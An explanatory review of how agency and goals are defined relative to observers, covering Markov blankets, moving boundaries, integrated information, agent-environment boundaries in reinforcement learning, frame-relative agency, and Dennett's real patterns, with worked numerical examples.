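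Whether a system with a memory can have a Markov blanket depends on whether the blanket condition is applied to a single moment or to whole histories. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left and then the lights go out. Nothing on the mouse's surface now indicates where the cheese is, but its brain does, so the inside and the outside remain dependent given the present surface. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, credit Martin Biehl with the general point that the single-moment condition seems to rule out accumulating knowledge inside a system. Whole histories seem the better choice for anything that learns. The history of the mouse's surface includes the moment when it saw the cheese, so the mouse can have a blanket.

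### Influence and independence

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of the blanket in the literature. One requires that the inside and the outside have no direct influence on each other, and the other requires that they be statistically independent, given the blanket, in the system's long-run distribution.

Biehl and colleagues prove that neither definition implies the other. Their counterexamples have four variables (outside, sensor, actuator and inside) that respond linearly to one another and to random noise. In the first system, the inside and outside have no direct influence on each other, but a correlation of 0.15 remains once the sensor and actuator are known. That correlation, calculated from the published matrix, amounts to about 0.012 nats. In the second system, the inside and outside influence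 each other directly, with a strength chosen so that exactly zero dependence remains once the sensor and actuator are known. A modeler who ignores dependence below 0.05 nats would find a blanket in both systems, whereas one who requires the absence of direct influence would find a blanket only in the first.

Millidge and colleagues point out that water can enter a bacterium only through the cell wall, yet osmosis gradually makes the concentrations inside and outside depend on each other. Their second example is a gas at equilibrium, where neighboring patches exchange molecules directly but the small fluctuations in their densities are uncorrelated. They also note that X-rays and gravity reach neurons without first acting on the senses, so the condition can hold only approximately for a real brain.

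Aguilera and colleagues tested two standard models in which the inside and the outside interact only through the proposed blanket. One was a pair of Lorenz systems, linked through one variable each. A Lorenz system is a set of three equations with chaotic behavior. Earlier researchers had found a blanket in this model after approximating its long-run distribution with a bell-shaped one. Aguilera and colleagues instead estimated the distribution from ten million simulated trajectories and found that the inside and the outside still clearly depended on each other once the blanket's state was known. The same method found almost no dependence between two unlinked systems, so it is unlikely to have produced the result.

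The other model was a network of six on-off units, small enough for exact calculation. At equilibrium, where every change is as common as its reverse, the blanket was perfect. When the units influenced one another unequally, the network left equilibrium and the blanket failed. The leftover dependence tended to grow with distance from equilibrium. Living things are far from equilibrium, so the finding counts against assuming that they have blankets. But both models are very small, and some researchers expect blankets to be more common in systems with many variables. Aguilera and colleagues regard that as speculation.

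These tests concern single moments. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, accept that such blankets are rare and define theirs over histories. They argue that a blanket over histories follows if the inside and the outside do not directly influence each other and their noise is independent. Those conditions are not enough when the surface is a collider, as when it shows whether two coin tosses match. A theorem of Sakthivadivel requires that the probability of the surface's history also split into one factor that depends only on the inside and another that depends only on the outside. It does so, for example, if each part of the surface responds directly to only one side and has its own independent noise. The pair of Lorenz systems can have a blanket over histories even though it fails the test at single moments, because each linking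 variable responds directly to only one side, but the observer has to record the surface continuously.

### Boundaries that move

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets can't be the boundaries of agents, because an agent's boundary moves with it. In this argument, a blanket is a fixed set of nodes in a graph of the world. If the nodes stand for places at particular times, a modeler can draw a blanket around something that stays still or moves predictably. But a mouse that goes wherever the cheese is will be on the left square in some runs and on the right square in others, so no fixed set of squares contains the whole mouse and nothing else.

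A Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution and not of one run, so finding out where the mouse went in one run doesn't help identify its blanket. The modeler could use a node for "the mouse at this moment", wherever it is, but would then have to identify the mouse before looking for its blanket.

John Wentworth replied that a blanket can be any random variable calculated from nodes, not just a set of them. One example is the temperature of the mouse's skin, wherever the skin is. This shows that a moving agent can have a blanket, but it doesn't explain how to find one. Demski accepted the point and marked the post as no longer endorsed. Wentworth later granted that the simplest version of the idea still lacks something about where the agent is. Demski still worried that a variable defined this way may have no clear place in a causal graph, which would make it hard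 to say what counts as the agent's input and output.

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm is designed to find moving boundaries. It labels each observed element as object, boundary or environment, and the labels can change over time. A system has too many Markov blankets for a blanket alone to identify an object, so the algorithm favors labels that give a simple description of the whole system's motion.

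Newton's cradle is a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. When applied to it, an older algorithm with fixed boundaries always picked out the middle ball as the object, while the new algorithm commonly found two solutions. In one, the object is whichever ball is swinging, the environment is the balls at rest, and the boundary appears only briefly during collisions. In the other, the balls at rest are the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Both are reasonable descriptions of the cradle. On a simulated burning fuse, the new algorithm sometimes labeled the burned part as the object, but solutions that picked out the flame scored higher. Simplicity can therefore rule out some boundaries, but more than one may remain.

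The method also sorts objects into types. Two objects belong to the same type if the histories of their boundaries have the same statistics. But what happens at a boundary depends on the environment as well as the object, so Beck and Ramstead describe their types as environment-specific. A mouse that lives with a cat and an identical mouse that lives without one could count as different types. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that the labels have metaphysical significance.

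### Integrated information

Integrated information theory makes the stronger claim that consciousness is a property of physical systems that doesn't depend on any observer. It holds that a number called Φ measures how much consciousness a system has. Φ is based on how much the system's present state reveals about its past state, beyond what its parts reveal separately. The calculation uses the division into parts that makes the least difference, and then the level of description that makes Φ largest.

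Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, give three reasons why version 3.0 of the theory does not define this number for physical systems in general:

- Φ needs a distance between states, and the theory singles one out only for on-off components. Take two components that both start at 0. If distances are added across components, the state (3, 3) is further from the start than (5, 0), at 6 against 5. If they are measured in a straight line, it is nearer, at 4.2 against 5. Φ also needs a distance between probability distributions, and several are available.
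- Φ assumes that all past states were equally likely. No such distribution exists for a quantity without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane.
- Φ assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose a number goes up or down by 1 at random, and the record shows only whether it is above a threshold. Its chance of staying above is 1/2 if it is just above and 1 if it is higher, so the record alone does not determine the probability. Since Φ takes a maximum over all levels of description, one such level is enough to leave it undefined.

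Barrett and Mediano add that any theory of this kind must define where one system ends and another begins, and that this definition cannot be fully observer-independent without a privileged distance. An unfixed distance is a more serious problem here than an unfixed list of variables is for a blanket test, because a modeler can report which variables she tested, but a quantity that is supposed to be as objective as mass cannot have a different value for each reasonable distance.

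### Moving the line inside one program

The line between a learning program and its environment can be moved without changing the program. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a game-playing program that shrinks the screen image before estimating how well each move will turn out. The shrinking step can count as part of the program or part of the game.

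Two standard quantities depend on this choice. A value function gives the expected total reward from each state onward. The Bellman error is the difference between a state's estimated value and the value implied by the next reward and the estimated value of the next state. In Jiang's smallest example, a program meets situation A or B with equal probability and has only one available action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The program cannot tell the situations apart and estimates a value of 0.5 for both. The errors below are mean squares calculated from this example.

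| Quantity | A and B are separate states | A and B are one state |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Bellman error | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reward guaranteed by a standard theorem | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction error on the recorded rewards | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The theorem subtracts twice the square root of the estimate's error from the best possible reward, which gives 0.5 − 2 × √0.25 = −0.5 in the left column. The program is equally wrong about individual rewards in both columns, but the error comes from its estimate on the left and from the randomness of the world on the right.

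The best possible performance can also depend on where the line is drawn. Suppose a mouse's eyesight is too blurred to show which side the cheese is on, so it finds the cheese half the time. If the eyes are part of the mouse, the best policy finds the cheese every time and the mouse is well below the optimum, but if they are part of the environment, no policy can succeed more than half the time and the mouse is already optimal. A measure that compares behavior with the optimum, as several goal measures do, can therefore give the same mouse either a low score or the highest possible one.

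Running more experiments doesn't settle where to draw the line between system and environment. To measure the Bellman error directly, an experimenter has to return the program to the same state many times. Restoring a copy of the computer's entire memory also resets its random-number generator, so the same future follows each time. If the experimenter instead replays the same screens and moves, what follows can vary. Jiang treats both as valid ways to reset a state, but for different boundaries.

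### What a shifting boundary can still tell an observer

Once a modeler has named the variables, the time scale and the kind of dependence, the leftover dependence is a fact about the system that others can check. In the two-bit example, it is 0 bits if she records the whole surface and 1 bit if she records only the second bit, and both values are correct. She can also infer from the 1 bit that her record misses something that links the two sides, and she can identify it by recording the first bit as well.

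A successful blanket reduces what an observer needs to know. If the history of what a mouse has seen, smelled and touched separates it from the rest of the room, then someone who knows that history can predict what goes on inside the mouse just as well without knowing where the cheese is. This affects which variables to include in a causal model, since the prediction can leave out anything that affects the mouse only through that history.

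A Markov blanket is poor evidence of agency. Beck and Ramstead point out that every microscopic element has one at every moment, and a stone has a surface just as a mouse does. A measure such as MEG or the agent-device test can assess whether the system inside the blanket pursues a goal, but only after a boundary has been chosen.

How a result changes with the choice of boundary can be informative. Pearson's spots had no blanket at their edge, but they had one when the boundary was a band about as thick as a spot's radius. That thickness shows how far a spot and its surroundings remain closely tied, which a single result of "blanket" or "no blanket" would not show.

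## The argument that agency exists only relative to a frame

In the examples so far, whether a mouse or a program counted as an agent could depend on the choice of boundary, causal variables, goal class or behavior model. Abel and colleagues combine dependences like these into a general argument that agency itself is relative to a frame.

### The premises

The argument starts from a 2009 definition in cognitive science. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, requires an agent to be an individual distinct from its surroundings, to be an active source of its interactions with them, and to regulate those interactions according to goals or norms. Abel and colleagues split the last requirement into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it, which makes four conditions. They argue that checking each condition requires first making a commitment, and they call the four commitments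 together a frame.

| Condition | Commitment needed to check it | How widely the verdict is supposed to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | A boundary | Nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries |
| Source of action | For example, a list of causal variables | In some cases, an agent appears with one plausible list and not with another |
| Goal | A principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones | Nearly all systems |
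| Adaptivity | A standard for which changes in behavior count | Many systems |

Each premise has an example. Niels Bohr observed that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it could count as performing the action of falling, even though the energy came from the ball. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

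Since a system must meet all four conditions to be an agent, Abel and colleagues infer that agency depends on the frame too. They expect this to hold whatever exact definition of agency people settle on. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof to later work.

### What the premises support

On a modest reading, the conclusion is that nobody can measure a system's agency without specifying a boundary, some variables, a test for goals and a test for adaptation. This is true almost by definition, because the four conditions mention these things. On a bolder reading, every system counts as an agent in some reasonable frames and not in others. The premises do not establish this, since two of them concern only "some cases" and "many systems".

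A table with two standards of adaptivity shows the gap.

| System | Any change of output in response to input counts | Only a change in the rule counts |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed clock | Not adaptive | Not adaptive |
| Thermostat | Adaptive | Not adaptive |
| Mouse that learns where the cheese usually is | Adaptive | Adaptive |

Only the verdict on the thermostat depends on the standard. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that every policy is adaptive relative to some class of changes and not relative to another. As they state it, the theorem allows any class of changes, so it does not show that two sensible standards would ever give different verdicts on the clock.

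The step from the four conditions to agency has a similar weakness, because a combination of frame-dependent properties can have the same value in every frame. If a system fails one condition in every reasonable frame, it is not an agent in any of them, even if whether it meets the other three varies. People could disagree about whether the clock has the goal of showing the right time, but it would still fail on adaptivity.

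The premises also differ in strength. In the case of individuality, moving a boundary changes which system the observer is asking about. If one observer judges the person and another judges the person with the stick, they don't disagree, just as two people don't disagree if one measures a child's height with shoes and the other without. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that individuality may differ from the other conditions in this way, but reply that their argument does not rest on it alone.

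The argument that the source of action depends on the frame relies on Kenton and colleagues, whose different lists of variables for a thermometer place the decision in different variables. But there is still an agent somewhere under each list. A better example is a mouse that responds only to cheese, because the algorithms find no agent if the log omits the cheese. Even this result shows only that the algorithms failed to find an agent, not that there is none, and adding the cheese to the log corrects it.

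The premise about goals is the broadest, and its main evidence is that a constant reward fits every behavior. This shows that an observer needs some principle for excluding trivial goals, but not that observers using different reasonable principles would disagree about nearly all systems. MEG and Dennett's test of usefulness, for example, both exclude the constant reward.

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where observers in different frames still agree about a great deal. A train passenger may move at 30 meters per second relative to the platform and at zero relative to the train, but observers in both frames agree on whether the train hits a barrier. Physicists also have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to the other. Without a similar rule for agency, nobody can work out in general which judgments observers with different frames must share.

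### Whether the commitments are arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the commitments arbitrary, but their argument shows only that the system alone does not determine them. A child's temperature reading depends on whether the doctor puts the thermometer under the tongue or against the forehead. The child's body doesn't determine which place to use, but the choice isn't arbitrary for a doctor checking for a fever.

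In their discussion, they ask which principles for selecting frames are defensible, and suggest that frames might be chosen by how well they predict or explain. No such principle could be defensible if there were no reason to prefer one frame over another. "Arbitrary" may therefore mean only "chosen independently of the system", in which case an observer can still have good reasons for the choice.

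### The missing cheese and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard argue for a related conclusion, that goal-directedness has no objective measure. They argue mostly from variations on the mouse example of MacDermott and colleagues, so one can calculate MEG for each variation.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from the example of the mouse on a board without cheese that the behavioral definition is too permissive, because it counts any agent as goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. In another variation, they replace the mouse with a stone that cannot move, so the stone's random and optimal behavior are the same.

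MEG returns zero in both cases. If no policy can change the expected utility, all policies do equally well, and the most random of them is the coin toss. The goal then predicts the mouse's behavior exactly as well as chance, whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard know this result and reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviors remain equally goal-directed toward the cheese. That would matter if MEG ranked each mouse against the best possible mouse, but it measures evidence in nats, and a score of zero means that the record contains none. The charge that MEG is too permissive therefore fails, though MEG still can't detect a mouse that really is seeking cheese on an empty board.

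The black hole is a harder case. It replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it moves. If the mouse always goes left, MEG is zero when the target variable is where the mouse ends up, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when the target is the route. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the verdict depends on how the modeler formalizes the situation. But both scores are correct, because they measure different things. The mouse's recorded moves give no evidence that it wants to reach the hole and strong evidence that it prefers the left-hand route.

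### How specific a goal is

Their objection about how specifically to describe goals is more fundamental. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be made more specific by adding another condition. For example, the mouse may want cheese, mozzarella, or one brand of mozzarella.

Experiments can distinguish some of these pairs. Suppose a mouse likes cheddar and is indifferent to brie. If cheddar is the only cheese ever on the board, "any cheese" and "cheddar" both score 0.69 nats. If half the runs offer brie instead, the mouse goes to the cheddar every time it appears and chooses at random, with even odds, when there is only brie. The goal "cheddar" then scores 0.35 nats and "any cheese" scores 0.13, so the experiment favors the narrower goal.

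No experiment can vary everything, so some pair of goals will always remain untested. Rajcic and Søgaard ask, for example, whether a mouse would be satisfied with the legal rights to the cheese. But ordinary physical properties are also never fully tested. Chemists regard solubility in water as a fact about salt, though nobody has tested whether salt dissolves in every possible circumstance. The objection does show that a report of a mouse's goal should list the alternatives the experiment could tell apart. It is weaker against the claim that the mouse is pursuing something, because "cheddar" and "any cheese" both predict the mouse's behavior better than chance.

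### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG's causal model allows only one agent. In their example of two competing mice, each mouse's best action depends on what the other does, so the causal diagram contains a loop. Methods for solving such games exist, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model.

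Suppose a strong mouse always goes left to the cheese and drives off any rival, while a weak mouse always goes right, where there are only crumbs. In a model without the strong mouse, the weak one seems to avoid cheese. If the modeler includes the strong mouse and holds its policy fixed, going right is the best the weak mouse can do. Including the strong mouse also explains bluffing. If the strong mouse copies its rival's first step, a false start to the right is a good way for the weak mouse to reach the cheese on the left. The weak mouse's goal is therefore well defined once the model includes both mice.

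The computation may still be too large in realistic cases, which is a serious practical limit but doesn't bear on objectivity. The best move in most chess positions is also too hard to compute, yet it doesn't depend on the observer.

### Looking for goals inside a network

Looking for goals inside the system instead of in its behavior might avoid these problems. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt this, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals.

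They concede that the failure may lie in the classifiers. A simpler test would be to give each network examples from both tasks and see which examples it sorts correctly. If the results separate the two groups of networks, the groups do differ, and the experiment shows only that these classifiers could not detect the difference from the weights.

Their final position is milder than their title suggests. They accept that the measures can be useful, but ask researchers to state the assumptions prominently and to use the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to simulate many interacting agents and observe features such as persistence, without attributing goals. This also involves choices, because an observer who records persistence has to decide what the system is persisting in.

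### A condition inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. Their argument is incomplete because they object to this consequence without showing that any of the four premises is false.

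Their main contribution is an alternative, a condition that they think every agent must meet and that researchers can test in the system itself. They distrust verdicts based on behavior alone, since the best poker player may lose through bad luck. They therefore sort systems by how they transform inputs into outputs:

- Class I systems react to the present input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have an internal state that carries information about past inputs, but they follow a fixed rule.
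- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. If I is the input, R the output and T the current rule, and we leave out random noise, a Class III system obeys

R_t = T_t(I_t) and T_(t+1) = G(T_t, R_t),

where G describes how the rule changes.

But G is fixed, so a modeler can regard T as part of the system's internal state, which changes from step to step like any other memory. The system then follows one unchanging rule for producing outputs and updating its state, and so belongs in Class II. The modeler has changed only what counts as "state" and what counts as "rule", not the system itself. Abel and colleagues describe the same choice under adaptivity.

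The paper's examples confirm that the choice matters. An ideal memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to it. Kagan and colleagues place it in Class II because the equations governing its resistance stay the same. They place a modified memristor in Class III because its sensitivity and offset adjust to its recent activity, although fixed equations govern those adjustments too. They also put recurrent neural networks in Class III. After training, such a network applies one fixed rule to its input and internal state, much as the ideal memristor does.

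Thermostats appear in two classes, with on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though engineers use "bang-bang" to mean on/off control. The class depends on how much the model includes. A thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 needs a memory, because its state at 20 degrees depends on whether it was already heating. The thermostat that Kagan and colleagues simulate for Class I switches at regular intervals whatever its input, so it does not respond to temperature.

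Their measurements still show a real difference between the two memristors. They fed each device a signal that sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the strength of its response in overlapping four-second windows. After settling, the ideal memristor's response stayed constant, while the modified one's rose. They explain that too long a window would average such changes away. So once someone has specified a time scale, whether a device's response drifts is a fact about the device. The measurements do not settle whether this kind of drift is necessary for agency.

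### Norms that a living system sets for itself

The best-developed alternative is the organizational view of agency. Its defenders include Barandiaran and colleagues, whose definition Abel and colleagues borrowed. In the original version, a system must define its own individuality and generate its own norms to be an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues say explicitly that judging the system's behavior by an observer's goals is not enough.

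They support this with a regress argument. If an agent counted as an individual only because an observer drew a boundary around it, the observer would also be an agent and would need another observer to draw a boundary around it, and so on. Something must therefore be an individual without an observer. The argument works against the claim that observers create agents, but it doesn't refute the claim that anyone who measures agency has to specify a boundary, because specifying where a cell ends is different from making the cell.

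On this view, living things avoid the regress because they continually produce and repair the parts that separate them from their surroundings. This also gives them norms, because some conditions keep the process going and others stop it. A cell can therefore fail in a way that a planet following its orbit cannot. Barandiaran and colleagues apply their conditions for agency to a range of cases.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Serves its own norm? | Agent in this case? |
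|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming toward food it needs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hardest condition to define was interactional asymmetry, which concerns whether a system is the source of its actions. Barandiaran and colleagues require that the system sometimes change the conditions of its interaction with the environment, as a diver does by jumping off a cliff. Energy use does not identify the source of an action, because a gliding bird controls its flight with slight wing movements while the wind carries it. Statistical influence also fails to identify it, because the diver falls in almost the same way as a person who slips off the cliff.

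Their formula for this applies over a limited time interval, which someone has to choose. Suppose the kitten mewed and its mother then came to warm it. The mother is the source of the warming if the record starts when she arrives, but the kitten arguably is if the record starts a minute earlier.

### Where the limits of survival lie

Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, modeled self-set norms by simulating a simple metabolism that can move toward higher concentrations of a resource. For each level of the resource, the model shows which internal states are viable and which are precarious, meaning the system will tend to die unless conditions change. The "normative field" is the change in conditions that would bring a precarious system back to viability. They call behavior normative if its effects correlate positively with that field.

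An invented cell with simpler arithmetic shows how this works. The cell loses 2 units of a vital chemical every hour. Where food is scarce, it makes 3 units an hour if it has at least 10 in stock and 1 unit otherwise. Where food is plentiful, it needs only 5 in stock to make 3 units an hour. With 12 units, the cell is viable in either place. With 7 units and scarce food, it loses a net 1 unit an hour and dies after seven hours, unless it reaches plentiful food within the first two. Moving toward the food is therefore good for the cell because of its chemistry, whether or not any observer wants it to survive.

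This improves on a list of goals that the modeler draws up, because it uses a fact about the system to select one goal from the many that would fit its behavior. That matters because, as *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) explains, if any state that an observer can describe as preferred were enough for agency, we could not distinguish norms that a system generates from functions that a user imposes. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behavior, but their norms have different origins.

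The modeler still makes choices, though fewer and better constrained ones. They have to select the physiological variables that describe viability and the period over which the system must survive, since every cell dies eventually. Norms also have more than one natural source. Barandiaran and Egbert contrast their view with the evolutionary account, in which a trait's proper function is whatever natural selection favored it for. A salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies succeeds by the evolutionary standard, but its journey destroys the organization that made it possible. Defenders of the organizational view have tried to extend it to reproduction. Until the two accounts agree, a modeler has to choose between them on grounds other than the salmon's behavior.

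A similar problem arises with people. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms that belong to self-sustaining patterns other than metabolism, such as psychological and cultural ones. A smoking habit sustains itself because each cigarette strengthens the desire for the next, but it also damages the smoker's lungs. Lighting a cigarette therefore succeeds by the habit's norms and fails by the body's, so observers have to specify which pattern they are asking about.

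Researchers who base agency on self-maintenance also disagree about how much of it agency requires. López-Díaz and Gershenson think that Barandiaran and colleagues set the threshold too low, and reserve the term "agency" for systems that adjust their interaction with the environment in anticipation of possible futures. They also acknowledge that a structure's role in their causal account can change with the scale and the phenomenon being explained. The organizational view therefore answers many questions about what is good for a cell, but does not establish where agency begins.

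### Frames with a mathematical definition

Abel and colleagues left the mathematics of frames to others, and two later papers supply parts of it. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* lets an observer choose a boundary and a set of good states. The system then counts as succeeding if there is a "regulating set", a non-empty set of joint states of system and environment, all of them good, that the two never leave once they are in it.

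Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on when the temperature reaches 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21. The room then goes through four states again and again:

The heater is on at 19 and 20 degrees, off at 21, still off when the temperature falls back to 20, and on again at 19.

If the observer counts 19 to 21 degrees as good, these four states form a regulating set and the thermostat succeeds. If the observer counts only 20 degrees as good, or only temperatures above 21, no regulating set exists and the thermostat fails. The observer chooses the standard, but how the heater and room behave determines whether the thermostat meets it.

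Under the theorem, any system that succeeds can also be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment. In this interpretation, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off. Each new reading changes these beliefs consistently. A doorstop can also satisfy the definition, but it has only one state, so its supposed beliefs never change. The good-regulator paper treats such an interpretation as trivial and advises against taking it too seriously.

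The same paper considers three ways to remove the observer: studying every possible boundary and goal at once, scoring the choices numerically, or using biology to make some of them. The last could mean defining the good states as those in which the system still exists. This would connect the theorem to the organizational view, but it would require a definition of what counts as still existing.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines agency relative to a utility function and a rule of rationality. A variable is an agent relative to both if the rule allows its policy in every context, including every combination of other agents' policies. This definition can be applied to the competing mice because it does not require either one to be alone. To set aside trivial goals, Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its policy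 changes from one context to another.

They also prove that redescribing a system cannot always turn it into an agent. Suppose a modeler groups several variables into one, and each variable's rule stays the same whatever happens elsewhere. If every setting of the coarse model corresponds to a possible intervention on the detailed one, and the coarse model preserves all the information that feeds into the group, the group cannot be a non-trivial agent.

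The condition about information is necessary. A mouse might follow a fixed rule, approaching cheddar and avoiding brie, while a coarse log records both as "cheese". When the share of cheddar falls from 90 percent to 10, so does the mouse's recorded rate of approaching "cheese". The mouse seems to have changed its policy only because the log merges two cheeses that the mouse treats differently.

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to describe a whole country as one agent. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country may pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new pollution levels with a model in which each country has a single utility function. They compared this model with a baseline that always predicts no change.

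| How citizens decide | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, which makes voters pay for their effect on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The modeler chose to describe each country as an agent in all three simulations. This removed 95 percent of the error under the first procedure and 89 percent under the second, but made predictions 9 percent worse under the third. The third result depends on the kind of utility function the modeler tried, and a richer one might do better. But when the outcome depends on which citizen the lottery picks, it's hard to see how a single national goal could help predict it.

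## Whether an observer-relative pattern can still be real

In the voting simulations, the modeler decided to describe each country as one agent, but the voting procedure determined how well that description predicted pollution. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) defends a similar view of beliefs and goals in general. Observers choose which pattern to look for, but whether predictions based on it come true depends on how the system behaves.

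### Bar codes and bit maps

Dennett's simplest examples are six printed frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled each row with ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which gives five black squares side by side. It also reversed some dots at random, from 1 percent in the clearest frame to 50 percent in the worst, where the squares are invisible.

Anyone can transmit a frame dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than this "bit map", whether or not anyone has found it. For these frames, the shorter description is the rule for the squares followed by a list of exceptions. If a share p of the dots are exceptions, an efficient list takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where

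H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

The figures below assume that it takes 50 bits to state the rule.

| Share of dots reversed | Bits for the exceptions | Bits in total | Saving over the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| 33% | 823 | 873 | 27 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | None |

The pattern is therefore real in every frame but the last, where the rule doesn't help predict the dots. This doesn't depend on whether people notice the pattern. If someone rewrote a noisy frame in hexadecimal digits, each standing for four dots, it would look random to us even though the data would be the same. Dennett expects that creatures with other senses or interests would see patterns we miss.

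Two observers can also use different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses the plain bar code and allows for many errors, while Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise and is wrong only 5 percent of the time. If Jones is wrong 33 percent of the time, his rule saves 0.09 bits per dot and Brown's saves 0.71. But Brown has to calculate much more before each bet, so Jones may win as much money by betting more often. Animals face the same trade-off. A bird that eats insects tracks them one by one, while an anteater feeds across an area that has many ants without tracking each one.

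### A chess player made of squares

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows how a pattern can be real even when the underlying physics is complete. It runs on a grid of squares that are each on or off. If exactly two of a square's eight neighbors are on, the square stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it is on at the next step, and in all other cases it is off. This rule determines every later state of the grid.

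Some groups of squares behave like objects. A "glider" has five squares and reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. Someone who recognizes a glider can predict that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without working out the steps in between. This prediction is less reliable than applying the rule, because another object may get in the way.

Large enough arrangements of such objects can carry out any computation, including a chess program. Dennett cites an estimate that a self-reproducing machine of this kind would take up about ten trillion squares. An observer who knew which squares stood for which pieces could predict much of what the chess program did next by looking for a good move. Without that knowledge, the observer would have to update trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps. A person could use only the chess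 description, even though the physical description is complete and never wrong.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. Dennett replies with a second set of frames. These began with black dots clustered loosely around five centers, and a program then sharpened the edges by repeatedly giving small groups of dots the color of the majority. The results look much like the bar code, although no step printed ten black dots and then ten white ones. The bar-code rule works for predicting the dots in both sets. If Dennett is right, a failure to find a goal written in a network's weights, such as the failure Rajcic and Søgaard report, would not show that the goal description is false.

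List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, considers Dennett's definition too dependent on an interpreter, because anything that observers can usefully predict by treating it as an agent is then an agent by definition. List instead treats explanatory success as evidence of agency. On this view, choice and control belong to the level of agents, not the level of physics. Without these concepts, the social sciences would have to explain people the way physicists explain drifting air molecules.

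The two views differ when a goal explains none of a system's behavior. On a board with no cheese, for example, knowing that a mouse is looking for cheese doesn't help predict its moves. For List, the mouse could still be an agent, even though the board provides no evidence that it is. Dennett can call it an agent only by appealing to how well the goal predicts its behavior elsewhere.

### How much compression, and in which language

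Dennett's definition sets no minimum saving, so saving one bit would be enough to make a pattern real. But small savings can happen by chance. In any language fixed in advance, at most about one frame in 2^k can be shortened by k bits. A saving of one bit is therefore almost no evidence of a pattern, whereas the 27 bits saved at 33 percent noise would occur by chance in at most about one frame in 134 million. An observer can require a larger saving when a mistake would be more serious.

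This calculation also answers the complaint that one can divide any data into pattern and noise in endlessly many ways. Most of these divisions save nothing, because listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as the rule saves.

The choice of language is a more serious difficulty, as it was for simplicity priors. If the rule for the squares took 100 bits to state instead of 50, the frame with 33 percent noise would need 923 bits and its pattern would no longer count as real. With more data, the two languages would agree. For 9,000 dots at the same noise level, the rule saves about 766 bits before its own length is subtracted, so the pattern is real in both. Dennett also considers a code that names each frame with a letter, which looks far shorter than any rule. He answers that a general code needs a name for every possible frame, so the longest names take 900 bits.

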